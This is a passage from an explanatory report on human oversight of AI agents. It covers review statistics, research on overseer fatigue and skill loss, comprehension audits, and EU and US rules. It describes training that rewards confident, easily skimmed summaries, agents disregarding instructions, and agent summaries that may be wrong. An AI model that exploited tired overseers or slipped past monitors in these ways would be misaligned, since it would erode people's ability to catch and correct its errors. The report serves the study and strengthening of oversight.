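| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

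The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Most of their additional work was approving pull requests without comment.

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) an earlier change fell slightly. This is good evidence that quality did not suddenly collapse. If reviewers had let through a lot of broken code, developers would have had to revert much of it.

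The revert rate is much weaker evidence that the code was as good as before. A change is reverted only if somebody notices the fault and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. Reverts also miss faults that surface much later and code that works but is hard to maintain. Even if the share of changes reverted stays the same, the number of faults can rise as developers make more changes. At the level of AI use in April 2026, there were an estimated 1.4 times as many reverts per developer as before, and 1.8 times as many pull requests.

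Bug fixes per developer rose faster than the total, to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes repaired old faults or new ones from AI-written code. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is some evidence against new faults as the explanation. But the data did not show which files each change affected, so the researchers treat this as only suggestive.

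The company expanded automated review as human review declined, so the figures cannot separate their contributions. The human reviews may have caught little that mattered, or the automated reviewers may have caught what the missing human reviews would have. A revert count also doesn't measure how many of the developers still understand the code, and they will need that understanding when an automated reviewer misses something.

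### The dispute over the human in the loop

A human in the loop is a person who approves, corrects or stops what a system does as it operates. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that current agents wear down the abilities this person needs.

Their argument starts with the workload of an agent's user, who must finish a job while judging a rapid stream of plans, actions and explanations. After enough requests for approval, users stop reading them closely. Meanwhile, the agent does the work that used to keep users' skills in practice, so they lose track of the situation and become less able to recognise a mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this in 1983 as an irony of automation, because the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases that need human intervention.

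Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval to train and evaluate AI systems. A tired overseer may approve a confident summary that is easy to skim and reject a more careful one that is harder to read. If developers count these approvals as successes, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make careful oversight even harder.

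The evidence for lasting damage is uneven. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, cite a randomised experiment in which developers who learned a new programming library with AI help were worse afterwards at understanding, reading and debugging code. This is strong evidence of harm to learners. For experienced overseers, Mitchell and colleagues rely more on self-reports, studies of other kinds of automation, and the developer interview study, which Passi also co-wrote. Nobody has followed a group of overseers for a year to see whether they catch fewer errors at the end. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants missed nearly half of the wrong answers within an hour, so part of the problem exists before any skill has had time to decay.

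Mitchell and colleagues want to keep the overseer, but they want developers and employers to treat the overseer's needs as seriously as the agent's abilities. For example, an interface could make people record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, or group related actions for people to judge together. Employers could schedule breaks, have staff regularly do the work without AI, and make sure the person who approves the work does not profit from approving it.

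They also suggest planting known errors to see whether the overseer finds them. If someone catches 11 of 20 planted errors, the organisation can roughly estimate how many real ones get through, which it cannot do from a count of reverts. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, though, and the test is a form of workplace monitoring, which can cause stress. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that employers could misuse the results to judge performance.

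They answer several objections. One is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the person must authorise while a long plan unfolds. Another is that better explanations will solve the problem. They agree that tools help, but say explanations can also increase misplaced trust, as the new interface for Magentic-UI seems to have done. A third is that well-aligned agents will not need overseers. They reply that this depends on future advances, but people already use agents, and that even a capable agent will fail when its users want conflicting things.

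That last point is also a good reason to keep a person responsible. Some questions about an agent's work have no right answer until somebody decides what they want. The aquarium charged different prices on different days, and the three participants who noticed each wanted a different calculation, based on the average price, the highest price or weekends only. A better agent could have pointed out the choice, but it could not have known which calculation the family would prefer.

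Responsibility can also make people check more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and deferred less to automation. They worry most about companies that use AI to develop AI, where a flaw that gets into a trained model may be impossible to detect or require expensive retraining. They consider approval meaningless if the person giving it doesn't understand what they are approving.

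They propose that an independent auditor test this understanding. The auditor would pick a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and question the people responsible for up to about 90 minutes. Those people could use AI to find and display material but not to answer. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them would have to give an adequate explanation. If they failed, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until the problem was fixed. The result would not count against them in performance reviews.

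A modest number of audits could reveal a widespread problem. If a share *f* of all work would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*.

If a quarter of the work fails, 17 audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, but if only one piece in 20 fails, it would take 90 audits to have the same chance. Nobody has reported trying such audits, and they would need auditors as expert as the staff they question. Passing an audit would not prove the work correct, because a person can explain a design well and still overlook a mistake in it.

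Under both proposals, people should not approve what they do not understand. The proposals differ on what should happen when people no longer understand the work. Mitchell and colleagues would change the overseer's tools and working conditions, and would respond to a missed test error with a break, a different task or more training. Bodkin and colleagues would stop the release. Their proposal is stricter because it limits the pace of the work to the pace at which people can understand it.

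The sharper disagreement is with the industry's direction. Boris Cherny, the creator of Anthropic's Claude Code, has described a stage at which hundreds or thousands of agents run while people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Bodkin and colleagues quote this to show that nothing at that stage checks whether anyone understands the result. Supporters could reasonably reply that reading everything was never realistic and that automated reviewers do not get tired, but people who watch only the exceptions rely on a monitor to detect them.

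People who talk about "human control" can also want different things from it. *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) compared two new Reddit communities about agents and found that both discussed the term. It meant permissions, spending limits and reliability in the community for people who run agents, while in the community about a social network for agents it was more about trust and whether an agent's statements should be taken as its own.

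### What the law asks

The most explicit legal duty is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for problems, resist relying on it too much, and override or stop it.

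The duty depends on what a system is for. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that agents that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness are high-risk. Agents that write ordinary software usually are not, so Article 14 would not cover most of the coding teams in the studies above.

*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) criticises the article for assuming that people can follow an agent's behaviour in real time and that stopping or reversing its actions is technically possible. Neither is certain even with one agent, and delegation makes both harder.

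Suppose a recruitment agent has one agent read the applications, a second rank the candidates and a third write to them. If the first agent drops a qualification from somebody's record, the second may rank the candidates sensibly using bad information, and the recruiter can't see the mistake in the shortlist. Nannini and colleagues say that Article 14 was written for a more bounded system, one that presents its output to a person. In a chain like this, perhaps nobody ever sees the intermediate results, and no validated method exists for deciding whether the oversight is adequate for the risk along the whole chain. They leave open whether supervision from a distance or a later audit could satisfy the article, or whether the EU would have to amend it.

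*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting an agent's limits outside the model, because the agent may disregard an instruction. For example, an agent that reads applications should have no means of sending email, whatever its instructions say. An agent that creates other agents should generally give them only part of its own permissions.

Nannini and colleagues also distinguish permission from authority. A program can check whether an agent has permission to send rejection letters. Authority means that the right person makes an informed decision about the letters that matter before they go out. They found no existing product that manages and records authority for individual actions. If an action can't be undone and the remaining risk would be unacceptable, later review is not enough, and a person has to be able to step in before the action is taken.

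The whole team does not have to stop while it waits for a person. In the recruitment example, the software could hold a doubtful rejection and any step that depends on it while the other agents keep arranging interviews. This requires a reliable record of which steps depend on which, much like the shared plan that the army's assistant used.

Companies have more time to prepare than the Act originally gave them. Nannini and colleagues wrote in April 2026, while the EU was still negotiating a postponement. The amendment has been in force since 27 July, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety rules begin on 2 August 2028.

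The United States is at an earlier stage. NIST, the federal standards institute, launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026. A related request for comments on security and how to identify agents closed on 9 March, and as of April NIST was still gathering information. According to Nannini and colleagues, NIST has recognised that people cannot, in practice, provide meaningful real-time oversight of agents that run on their own for long periods.

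### Can one person fairly answer for the team?

Nannini and colleagues cite the legal scholar Fink's warning that the overseer could become a "liability sponge", blamed for failures that nobody in that position could have prevented.

A rough calculation shows how easily this could happen. Participants in the last Magentic-UI study took an average of 221 seconds to judge an answer with the new interface. At that rate, a person could judge about 130 answers in eight hours without a break. If a team of 20 agents produced 400 answers a day and 40 were wrong, the overseer would see about 13 of the wrong ones. With the same success rate as the participants, the overseer would catch seven of those, and the other 33 wrong answers would get through.

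Blaming the overseer for each of those 33 errors would be unfair. But if the overseer chose to have the team produce 400 answers, it could be fair to ask why. People can answer for decisions they were free to make, such as which tasks to delegate, what the agents may do, which results to check first, and how to respond to a warning.

The overseer therefore needs the authority to slow the team down, withdraw an agent's permissions and refuse a release. This authority does little good if the overseer loses a bonus by using it, which is why Mitchell and colleagues want employers to drop output targets that discourage scrutiny. The developers in He and colleagues' study had a public target for pull requests, but the company had set no target for how many a person should review.

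Overseers also need enough time to check the work. An organisation can estimate how long a proper check takes and limit the amount of work that needs checking to what its staff can manage. In the example, this would mean reserving human checks for the 130 answers where an error would do most harm and finding another safeguard for the rest. If no other safeguard exists, the team is producing too many answers.

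Giving the overseer the right information is harder. A complete log contains more than anyone can read, and an agent's own summary may be wrong. The overseer needs a short account of what the team assumed, could not find and left undone, with a way to check the important points against an independent record. Grunde-McLaughlin's participants valued the list of assumptions, and several wanted to know what the agent had looked for but not found. For a team, the account would also have to cover what one agent passed to another, because the recruiter in the earlier example could not have found the missing qualification without that information.

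An overseer will still miss things. Military commanders also answer for actions they never saw, but soldiers are responsible for their own conduct too. An agent cannot share the blame, so more of it should fall on the organisations that built and deployed the agents. EU law partly reflects this. Nannini and colleagues advise providers to assume that courts will treat a breach of the AI Act's main requirements as strong evidence that a product is defective.

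In the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, several people can share responsibility for a piece of work, as long as each important part has someone who understands it. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest that if one of these people leaves, the remaining staff should have about two months to regain the missing knowledge before they must stop building on the work.
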